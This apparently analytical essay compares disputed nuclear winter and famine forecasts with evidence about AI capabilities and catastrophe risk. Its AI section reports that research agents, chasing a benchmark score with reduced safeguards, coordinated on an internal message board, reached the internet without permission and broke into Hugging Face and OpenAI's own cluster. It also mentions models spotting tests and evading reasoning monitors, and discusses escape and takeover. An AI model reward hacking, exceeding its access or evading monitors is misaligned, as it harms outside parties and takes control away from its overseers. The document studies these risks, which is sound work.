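The best-known challenge came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues used the scenario of Robock's group, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. They first ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, as earlier researchers had assumed, and the climate responded much as it had in the earlier studies. Then they simulated the fires, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. With the soot at those heights, none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

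The two sides largely agree about what soot does once it is high enough in the atmosphere and differ little on how much this war would produce, but they disagree about the fire. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes their opposite conclusions to how each group treats the source of the soot and the kind of fire that follows the bomb. Robock and colleagues objected that Los Alamos had simulated a fire in a thinly built suburb rather than a dense city, and the Los Alamos group replied in print in 2019.

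Later work suggests that the objection is partly right. Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, simulated the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). According to ZME Science, fires in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. This result also doesn't fit well with Ross's view that scientists' conclusions have followed their employers' interests, with universities finding severe effects and weapons laboratories playing them down. Ross may well be right about the general pattern, but we can't work out how high smoke will rise from who employs the scientists.

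Moisture also affects how high the soot rises, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses, which pushes the plume higher, as in a thundercloud. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, argue that even the plumes of burning cities need this heat to get that high. They calculate that a dry plume would have to be at least 60 °C warmer than the surrounding air at the top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and their simulated dry plumes were only half that much warmer. If Los Alamos left condensation out, as critics say, it may have underestimated how high the soot would rise. But condensation also makes rain, which may wash out part of the soot on its way up, so a moist plume isn't necessarily worse for the climate.

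Congress asked the National Academies to review research on the environmental effects of nuclear war. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces these effects from detonation to food supply. It does not take sides in the scientific dispute or run new models, and fallout was outside its scope. The committee found that uncertainty grows with each step and is especially large for the fires and their emissions, as well as for how societies would respond. It called the removal of soot by rain a major unknown. It also criticized many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's stockpiles hold, and proposed 2,000 warheads for modeling a large war.

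Research since then has mostly assumed an amount of soot rather than calculating it. As Rambler points out, the Exeter study took its figure of 5 million tonnes from the India-Pakistan scenario without working out what would burn in eastern Europe. In its simulation, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C on average in the first year, and parts of Russia cooled by up to 5 °C. Cheung and colleagues simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia. More than two-thirds of it never rose above about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes raised the peak amount above that height from 2.0 to 5.2 million tonnes, so the long-term cooling more than doubled. With the smaller amounts, the land warmed briefly in the first summer. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, but it probably won't be able to settle how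 high the soot would rise unless someone learns more about the fires.

### From cooling to famine

Most deaths in a nuclear winter would come from hunger. The most cited estimate is by Xia and colleagues (2022), who combined climate, crop and fishery models. These are four of their scenarios. The first three are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war of the United States and its allies against Russia.

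| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed by the bombs | Without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the last row, famine kills about fifteen times as many people as the bombs do. The study used a world population of 6.7 billion, so roughly a billion people would still be alive. Australia does comparatively well because it grows a lot of wheat, which suffers little or even benefits in the model.

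The figures depend heavily on what people do. They assume that international trade in food stops, that each country distributes its own food to keep as many people alive as possible, and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. If people instead ate all of that grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, everyone could survive even with 47 million tonnes of soot. With the same climate, famine deaths could therefore range from none to 2.5 billion. With 150 million tonnes, crop calories fall by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years, and sharing could not make up the loss. The model leaves out some factors that would make matters worse, such as ruined ports and a shortage of tractor fuel, and some that would help, such as switching to hardier crops.

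All of this assumes the soot estimates are correct. If Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos are right about how high the soot rises, the figure in the first row is far too large. Their result can't be applied directly to the last row, because they simulated a regional war, not the burning of American and Russian cities.

### Has the theory held up badly?

Landau-Taylor writes that the nuclear winter models "have not held up well to empirical verification". He cites the oil wells that burned in Kuwait in 1991, whose smoke did not rise as predicted, and the 2017 Canadian wildfires, whose smoke reached the stratosphere but disappeared sooner than the models predicted.

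He is right about Kuwait. Sagan had publicly warned of serious effects on the region's climate, and they didn't occur. But the wells burned as hundreds of separate fires and never merged into one large column of hot air, so they were a poor test of what a burning city would do. The wildfires are a better test, and the results are mixed. They confirmed that smoke can lift itself, which was one of the more speculative parts of the theory. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 climbed to about 35 kilometres, and instruments could still detect it more than a year afterwards. Xia's group cites the Canadian fire in support of its simulations, while Reisner and colleagues cite large forest fires in support of theirs.

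These fires also put far less black carbon into the stratosphere than the war scenarios do. Cheung and colleagues estimated that the Australian smoke in the stratosphere weighed 0.9 million tonnes, of which 2.5 percent, or about 22,000 tonnes, was black carbon, the part that absorbs sunlight best. The regional war scenario has over 200 times as much, and the superpower scenario nearly 7,000 times as much. Smoke from burning cities would also contain a higher proportion of black carbon than forest smoke does, so the lifetime of wildfire smoke is an uncertain guide to the lifetime of city soot.

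Landau-Taylor's verdict fits the TTAPS paper best, because within three years better models predicted milder cooling than the paper's deep freeze. The verdict is too strong for the field as a whole. Several independent models, including the one at Los Alamos, support the claim that soot high in the atmosphere would cool the world, but nobody has tested at the right scale whether burning cities would put it there. He has a stronger case when he says that experts have no widely accepted argument that nuclear bombs would destroy civilization, although the Academies' report doesn't support the conclusion that they wouldn't.

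### What is left of the contrast

The contrast between proven nuclear weapons and unproven AI capabilities is complete when the harm is the destruction of a city, but much of it disappears when the harm is extinction, because the power to kill everyone was always hypothesized. Forecasters inferred it from things people had observed, such as the dust from Bravo and the fire at Hiroshima. Toon's lecture notice still gives a range of deaths from none to the entire population of the planet.

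Extinction now looks unlikely even after a large nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* finds that a war would probably not cause it directly, and *No Place to Hide?* predicts that the southern hemisphere would fare better than the northern and that many remote islands are unlikely to be targets. The collapse of civilization is harder to dismiss, because a famine that killed 5 billion people would surely be such a collapse. Whether a war could cause that famine depends largely on the unresolved question about soot.

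The a fortiori argument says that AI forecasts deserve even less belief because forecasts about proven weapons failed. This argument has a serious problem, because the weapons were proven but their power to end humanity was not, and no large nuclear war has happened to test it. The nuclear forecasts of extinction are therefore more like the AI ones than the argument assumes. Torres points out that Russell and Einstein relied on the best science of their day, that later studies found fears of total extinction overblown, and that warnings about AI may be exaggerated in the same way. This is a better argument for doubt than the fact that we are still here, because it rests on later research. But experts also overlooked a danger, since nobody worked out what the smoke of many burning cities might do to the climate until the 1980s, decades after Hiroshima burned in 1945.

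Nuclear winter still differs from an AI catastrophe in that it would begin with weapons that exist and whose energy physicists have measured, and the dispute over it has narrowed to a few physical quantities. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war, because its harms would spread through society in complex and uncertain ways. The comparison works less well for the first steps than for the later ones, where so much depends on how people behave. Researchers can learn more about soot by surveying the fuel in cities and sampling the smoke of large fires, and the Academies have asked them to do both.

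## What AI systems have been shown to do, and what catastrophe forecasts add

The evidence about what AI systems can do is much newer than the nuclear record, dating mostly from 2026, and it varies greatly in strength. The best evidence that a capability exists is a real-world event, followed by a controlled test by someone other than the developer. Results reported only by the developer are weaker, because the developer chooses what to test and publish. Some forecasts extend a measured trend to capabilities nobody has seen yet, and others infer a capability from theory alone. Capabilities forecast in either way are hypothesized, even if the trend looks smooth.

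### The break-in at Hugging Face

The strongest evidence concerns computer intrusion. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that most of the activity came from a research model it never meant to release and was testing with reduced safeguards.

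The behaviour began in training. On 12 May an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note on an internal server, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents later turned the server into a message board and used it to reach the internet without OpenAI's permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not know how much it mattered. They accidentally wiped the message board when they rebuilt the server, and by 8 July the agents had made another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

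The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Stuck agents began looking for solutions on outside services. Over several days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first note. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier without knowing whose agents were responsible.

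The agents were trying to get a better test score. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

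This fits one part of Yudkowsky's argument, that a machine could do harm without malice while pursuing an unrelated goal. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then prioritized the goal. But OpenAI had told these agents to exploit software and had weakened the safeguards that would normally restrain them. A model that attacked a company after being told to write a sales report would be stronger evidence for this argument.

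The basic facts of the attack are well supported, since Hugging Face published its own investigation. The explanation of why the agents acted as they did depends more on OpenAI's account. Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers most of the attack but not the two months in which the behaviour developed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the cause was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

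For the capability link, the incident settles the narrow claim that AI agents can find unknown flaws in a working company's systems and exploit them without a person directing the attack. It was also a small failure at the use link, because agents acted outside their operator's control for weeks. The incident shows much less about catastrophe. The reported damage was to computer systems and data. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company began stopping the test runs on the day of the alarm. The agents also coordinated poorly. One posted on the board that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

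### Simulated attacks

Tests give a better idea of how far this ability extends, because the tester knows what the target was and how often the model failed. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on an Anthropic model. One test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

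The simulated network had no staff defending it and little of the security software that real companies use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once inside. It could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed on a second network, which simulated industrial control systems. A month later, a newer version completed the attack on the second network in 3 of 10 attempts and the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

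AISI then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, broke it in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports a median run of about 15 hours, costing $168. AISI had planted a route through the network in its earlier tests, but this time the model had to find its own. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

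AISI ran Zero Energy with the model's protections against cyber misuse switched off, so the result reflects the model's abilities rather than what a member of the public could do with it. The network was smaller and simpler than a real company's. It had no cloud services, real users or security team, so the test didn't show whether the model could stay hidden from people looking for it. But UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the network was probably better defended than many real company networks.

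OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it rated an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cyber attacks. It had never given any model that rating before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applies the rating to a model that can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

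OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark of exploiting known flaws. Those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also exploited two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then directed it to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working exploits for both.

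OpenAI based the rating on its own threshold, tests and judgment. The software's maintainers can confirm the two new flaws once OpenAI has reported them, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether the finding extends from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems. A company might exaggerate to advertise its product, but this rating also obliged OpenAI to add safeguards and restrict access. The claim is probably close to the truth, and AISI's December test gives it some independent support, since GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy in every run it finished.

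Forecasters often extend these results into the future. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded that trend. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. After two years, models could complete tasks 8 times as long if the doubling time were eight months, and about 34 times as long if it were 4.7 months.

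### Biology

The evidence is much thinner in biology, which is probably the field where AI could most easily help a few people kill a great many. The best public experiment is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was not one known to cause disease. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

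Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that is not statistically significant. The trial was too small to show that AI gives novices no dangerous help in the laboratory, though people often cite it as evidence of that. So few people finished that the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to an increase of 2.6 times. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range that included no effect.

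The models are also old. The trial ended in August 2025, and every developer has since released several stronger generations. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their finding about the gap between test performance and practical use may hold for longer. The models had done very well on written biology tests, but participants struggled to get accurate answers from them, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

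Experts also expected too much before the trial, when they predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would succeed. AISI, however, underestimated AI when it expected its hardest network to last through 2026. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that experts may overrate AI where a person has to work with their hands and underrate it where the model can do the whole job on a computer.

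For newer models, the main public evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for models that can give serious help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for models that can do so with novel ones. In its July 2026 system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. This classification is partly precautionary, because a company can treat a model as dangerous without having shown that it is.

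The second threshold, CB-2, may not be far off. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, describes it as the point where a well-resourced team could use a model in place of extremely specialized experts. In June, Anthropic judged that its stronger Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that the model without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September. The *Review* notes that Anthropic's verdict depends heavily on tests that take a lot of human labour. Such tests are slow to repeat for each new model, and the newest automated test MCNAIR knew of dated from May.

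### AI that speeds up AI research

Many catastrophe forecasts assume that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. Progress could then become much faster, leaving people less time to notice and respond to a dangerous capability. So far only the companies can closely observe whether this is happening. In its July card, Anthropic says that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and does not meet its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, one level below Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The company had not released a model with that rating before.

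These statements concern different models, months and thresholds, so they don't contradict each other but are hard to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on changes to the company's own threshold for automated research. Outside reviewers have had some access. METR examined Anthropic's claims about an earlier model, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws partly on an unpublished Anthropic document that includes results from the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. That is better than no review, but nobody else can check the unpublished figures.

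Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which is a further problem with self-reported tests. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of this than its predecessor. In some tests it is also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Test awareness hardly affects the evidence for a demonstrated capability, since a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can. But it weakens the evidence that a model would behave well outside the test. It also makes a model's failure at a task less reassuring, because the model might have done worse than it could.

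### What the forecasts still need

Nothing AI systems have been shown to do so far comes close to causing human extinction. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to assume further conditions to predict that outcome, and those conditions depend on whether they expect misuse or loss of control.

A catastrophe through misuse requires a means of causing mass death and people willing to use it. The AI need not have goals of its own or escape anyone's control. At the capability link, it would have to give its users a weapon they could not otherwise have built. Anthropic's thresholds address this route to catastrophe. But a weapon that kills millions is still far from one that kills everyone, so a forecaster of extinction also has to argue for the effect link, which is no easier here than it was for nuclear war.

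If an AI system escaped human control, people would presumably try to stop it. To cause a catastrophe anyway, it would have to make and carry out plans that succeed against governments, companies and armies that know about the danger and are working together against it. To stay out of control, it would need computers, electricity and money that its former operators could not cut off. It would also need a way to kill people on an enormous scale, or to deprive them of what they need to live.

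The agents at Hugging Face showed only fragments of this. They divided up work and recovered quickly when they lost their message board, but OpenAI had wiped the board by accident, so they weren't overcoming an opponent. They also misunderstood how the grader worked, which was the fact that mattered most to their plan. And breaking out of a test environment is much easier than surviving outside it, because an agent that gets out may still depend on its operators for the resources it needs to run.

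The link between intrusion and mass death is even weaker. Hospitals and power stations run on computers, so a serious cyber attack could kill people. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. UNIAN reports that AI companies are preparing for a much larger attack, which might disrupt banks, the internet or the electricity supply. But even a long power failure across several countries would leave most of humanity alive, and people would be repairing the damage throughout.

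Some forecasters think the missing capabilities could arrive soon. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that if trends continue, AI systems capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, and adds, "We also might not." His caution is sensible because no system has shown any ability to overthrow governments, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Forecasters instead rely on trends in programming, mathematics and hacking, and assume that enough progress in these will bring the rest. They may be right, but the assumption comes from theory and no measurement supports it directly.

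### From a test score to a death toll

A physicist who knows a bomb's yield can estimate how many people it would kill in a given city using the area it would flatten, a census and the death rate at Hiroshima. The estimate might be wrong by a factor of two, but every step is based on measurements.

For AI, a similar calculation would look like this:

expected deaths = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per successful attempt

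A benchmark score is at most evidence about the second factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and only for targets like those in the test. Mythos Preview's success rate on the 32-step attack doubled in about a month, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. This doesn't show that the expected number of deaths from AI doubled too. Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack, and the deaths per success could be zero for nearly every target and very large for a few.

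Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them, so a higher score might eventually reduce the number of successful attacks. We therefore can't be sure even whether a higher score would lead to more deaths or fewer. Nuclear yield doesn't have this ambiguity, because making a bomb more powerful doesn't help its targets withstand it.

The scores also lack a common unit. A kiloton is the same amount of energy in every test, but the difference between 100 percent on one benchmark and 30 percent on another may reflect the benchmarks more than the models. A model that scores 100 percent could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. AISI's measure, the time a human expert would need, avoids some of these problems, but nobody has a way to convert hours of expert work into deaths.

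Sceptics are right that a benchmark score alone does not predict harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that the ability is harmless, because safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have needed more time. The Hugging Face incident came soon after the launch, and nobody could have predicted its date or size from a benchmark.

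The companies don't offer such a conversion either. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe hidden misalignment (goals at odds with what people intended) that shows up in all kinds of situations. If one did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 5 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance that such a misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards is 2 percent. If they mean 1 percent and 75 percent, the chance is 0.25 percent, one-eighth as high. Both readings are reasonable. The report also lists reasons its claims could be wrong, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes.

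Nuclear forecasters could use what was known about the weapons to make good estimates of the harm to one city, but not of the harm to humanity, because nobody could calculate how much soot would rise into the atmosphere. AI forecasters have no good way to estimate harm at either scale from what AI systems have been shown to do.

### What would count as a demonstration

The table grades the main capabilities as of December 2026 and gives an observation that would strengthen or extend the evidence for each.

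| Capability | Best evidence so far | What would strengthen or extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a real company without human direction | Real event | The same against a target with strong defences |
| Taking over a simulated network that nobody is defending | Independent test | Success against live defenders |
| Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems | Developer's report | Software makers confirm many such flaws |
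| Helping people to make known biological or chemical weapons | Developer's precautionary judgment | A large trial of harmless tasks with current models shows a clear benefit |
| Greatly speeding up AI research | Developers' reports, which are hard to compare | Outside auditors find a lasting acceleration, using a measure fixed in advance |
| Completing cyber tasks many times longer than today's | Extrapolated trend | Models complete such tasks |
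| Designing novel weapons | Hypothesized; one developer says its models fall short | Teams with AI match rare specialists on a harmless design task |
| Outperforming humanity strategically | Hypothesized | Wins against prepared human teams in many kinds of contest |
| Staying out of control for good | Hypothesized | A system survives serious attempts to shut it down |
| Killing most or all of humanity | Hypothesized | No acceptable test exists |

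Researchers could make several of these observations soon. AISI plans test networks with active monitoring and staff who respond to attacks as they happen. A better biology trial would mainly need more participants. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial that large would be expensive, but much less expensive than overestimating or underestimating how much AI helps novices.

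Researchers could also test escape without releasing a model. They could give it a sealed copy of part of the internet, with simulated companies that rent out computers, and ask experts to find and shut down every copy of the model. If copies repeatedly survived, the model would have demonstrated the capability on a small scale. Judging what this implied for the real internet would be harder, because a runaway model would face more opponents there but also have more places to hide.

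Researchers can test an AI system against stronger and stronger groups of people to see where it starts to lose, but they cannot test it against all of humanity. Even if it never lost, they would still have to extrapolate from the largest group they had tried to the whole world. That would be less secure than extrapolating blast pressure from a 15-kiloton bomb to a megaton bomb, because people change their tactics when they are losing.

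Observations could also lower an estimate. If the best models, with skilled operators and large budgets, kept failing against ordinary security teams for several years while their benchmark scores rose, that would count against forecasts that hacking scores will turn into strategic power. A large biology trial that found no benefit from current models would count against the misuse forecasts, at least for novices. It would be weaker evidence about expert teams, which are the attackers Anthropic had in mind when it called its judgment on Mythos 5 unclear.

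## The argument that unproven capabilities make AI forecasts weaker

When people forecast nuclear doom, the weapons already worked, governments owned thousands of them, and two alliances planned to use them on each other. Only the use link and the effect link were in doubt, and civilization is still here. A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on those two links too, but it also requires someone to build a machine that can do what no machine has yet done. If people overpredicted doom when the first link was already established, their forecasts deserve even less trust when it is not. This a fortiori argument (Latin for "with stronger reason") is the most natural way for a doubter to use the difference between the two cases.

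Writers tend to make this argument in parts. James A. Lewis, a technology specialist at a Washington think tank, makes two of them in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls AI "the latest in a series of panics", which includes the age of famine that the *New Republic* announced in 1964. He also says nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. Not every forecast on his list clearly failed. He includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and responds that Covid-19 killed 7 million. That is roughly the number of reported deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

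Lewis also thinks the nuclear danger was real, so he doesn't count the nuclear forecasts among the panics and can't use their failure against AI. The whole a fortiori argument requires both that the danger was real and that the forecasts were wrong. Both can be true, since a real danger may never lead to disaster. But evidence that the danger was real also makes the forecasters look less foolish for expecting disaster.

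Another part of the argument comes from a critic's reply to the communications strategy that MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published in May 2024. The critic argued that the track record of technology gives doom a low prior probability, meaning the probability before one looks at the particular case. He concluded that people "should generally be skeptical of purely theoretical arguments for doom".

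### What the extra link does to the numbers

Some invented numbers show how much the extra link matters. Suppose the chance of a large nuclear war in some period is 0.5 and the chance that it ends civilization is 0.1. The weapons exist, so the capability link is 1:

nuclear risk = 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5 percent

Now give AI the same two later links, and suppose there is an even chance that the dangerous capability arrives within the period:

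AI risk = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, or 2.5 percent

The extra link has halved the risk. But the later links need not be equal. Let c be the AI capability link, A the other two AI links multiplied together, and N the same product for nuclear weapons. The AI risk is greater when c × A > N, which means

A > N / c

If N is 0.05 and c is 0.5, A has to exceed 0.10, twice the nuclear product. In the table, N stays at 0.05 and c varies.

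| Chance that the AI capability arrives (c) | What A must exceed for AI to be the greater risk |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 1, which is impossible |

On these numbers, anyone who puts c at 5 percent or less can rank AI below nuclear war without an opinion on use or effect, but at 50 percent the ranking depends on both.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe generally think A is much larger than N. A nuclear war uses up its weapons and leaves people alive in places nobody targeted, whereas a hostile AI system that kept running could keep looking for survivors. If the use link is 0.3 and the effect link is 0.5, A is 0.15 and the AI risk is 7.5 percent, which is higher than the nuclear risk of 5 percent. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), put A close to 1, so on their view the risk is practically equal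 to c.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for c, as Lawfare summarizes it, has three parts. Some company executives plan to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and would profit from it. AI systems that automate AI research could speed up the work. And the laws of physics permit such machines, as they permitted aeroplanes and nuclear weapons when those seemed out of reach. They conclude that the technology "will predictably be developed at some point". Leaving the date open brings c close to 1. The value of c for the next twenty years could be much lower, and a doubter who asks about that period should compare that value with the nuclear risk over the same twenty years.

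It is also easy to count the extra link twice. Someone who says that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction this century has, if they were careful, already allowed for the chance that the capability never arrives. Lowering the 10 percent because nobody has demonstrated the capability would count that doubt again. The multiplication weakens a forecast only if the forecaster forgot the link or set its probability too high, and a critic has to show that they did.

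This arithmetic doesn't depend on the nuclear forecasts having failed. An extra uncertain link would lower the product just as much if every past forecast of doom had come true. The nuclear record is relevant only to the further claim that people who forecast doom assign their links too high a probability.

### Does the nuclear error carry over?

The main reply to the a fortiori argument is that the forecasts of nuclear doom were wrong about whether the weapons would be used. If I wrongly predict that my neighbour will fire the gun he owns, my mistake is evidence about how I judge neighbours, but not about how well I can predict who will buy a gun. Nuclear forecasters after 1945 never had to predict whether the bomb would work, so their failure has no direct bearing on whether a dangerous AI capability will arrive. It is a reason to lower an estimate of AI risk only if AI forecasters make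 the same mistake about misuse or loss of control.

The reasons that forecasts of nuclear doom failed may not apply to AI. Nuclear war depended on a handful of governments deciding to fight, and they had strong reasons not to. Far more people could misuse an AI system, and a few of them might want mass death. Losing control of an AI system could also cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to cause one. A forecaster who underestimated the caution of presidents in 1960 made a mistake that seems to have little to do with either misuse or loss of control.

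One of Russell's mistakes does seem to carry over to AI forecasts, however. He argued that only extinction, barbarism or world government lay ahead, which left out what happened, decades of tense peace between armed sovereign states. *Accuracy of arguments that are seen as ridiculous*, a LessWrong forum thread, compares his argument with the case for AI doom. One participant observes that the paths to survival turned out "wider than Russell imagined", and that anyone who had bet against him on a gut feeling that things would carry on would have won.

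Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of much the same thing in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They describe the book as offering a "stark binary choice" between successful alignment and total extinction, with no room for partial solutions or muddling through. Yudkowsky and Soares list so few outcomes because they think a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so nobody would get a second attempt. But Russell had reasons for his short list too, and it is hard for forecasters to notice that their own list is incomplete. The objection that a forecast leaves out intermediate outcomes seems a better use of the nuclear record than a general complaint about panics, because it concerns a particular step in the argument and a forecaster can answer it by naming those outcomes and saying how likely each one is.

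The doubter can still argue that forecasters have a general habit of overstating danger, which would affect every link. Suppose doom forecasters overstate each uncertain link by a factor of g. A nuclear forecast has two uncertain links, so it is too high by a factor of g². An AI forecast has three, so it is too high by a factor of g³. If g is 2, a stated nuclear risk of 40 percent should be 10 percent, and a stated AI risk of 40 percent should be 5 percent. The reply about the use link doesn't answer this version of the a fortiori argument, which also specifies how much more to discount the AI forecast.

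The argument requires that doom forecasters habitually overstate danger, and that this habit is as strong for capabilities as for the other links. There is some evidence for the habit. Baldwin overstated what bombers would do to civilization, and later research suggests that Russell's "quite likely" was too high. Civil defence officials understated the danger of fallout, but they weren't forecasting doom. People with high estimates have more reason to publish them, so published forecasts probably run high even if experts' estimates as a whole don't.

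The evidence about capabilities gives the doubter less support. Barnett and his co-authors complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate today's language models. A participant in the discussion under MIRI's post says that Yudkowsky also mocked the neural-network approach and played down the importance of computing power. If that is right, he underrated the method that worked. Britain's AI Security Institute also guessed too low about its hardest test network. Mistakes like these don't make a forecaster reliable, but a general habit of overestimating would not produce them. If g is 2 each for use and effect and 1 for capability, both forecasts are too high by the same factor of 4, and the nuclear record gives no reason to mark down the AI forecast more heavily than the nuclear one.

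### What happens as capabilities appear

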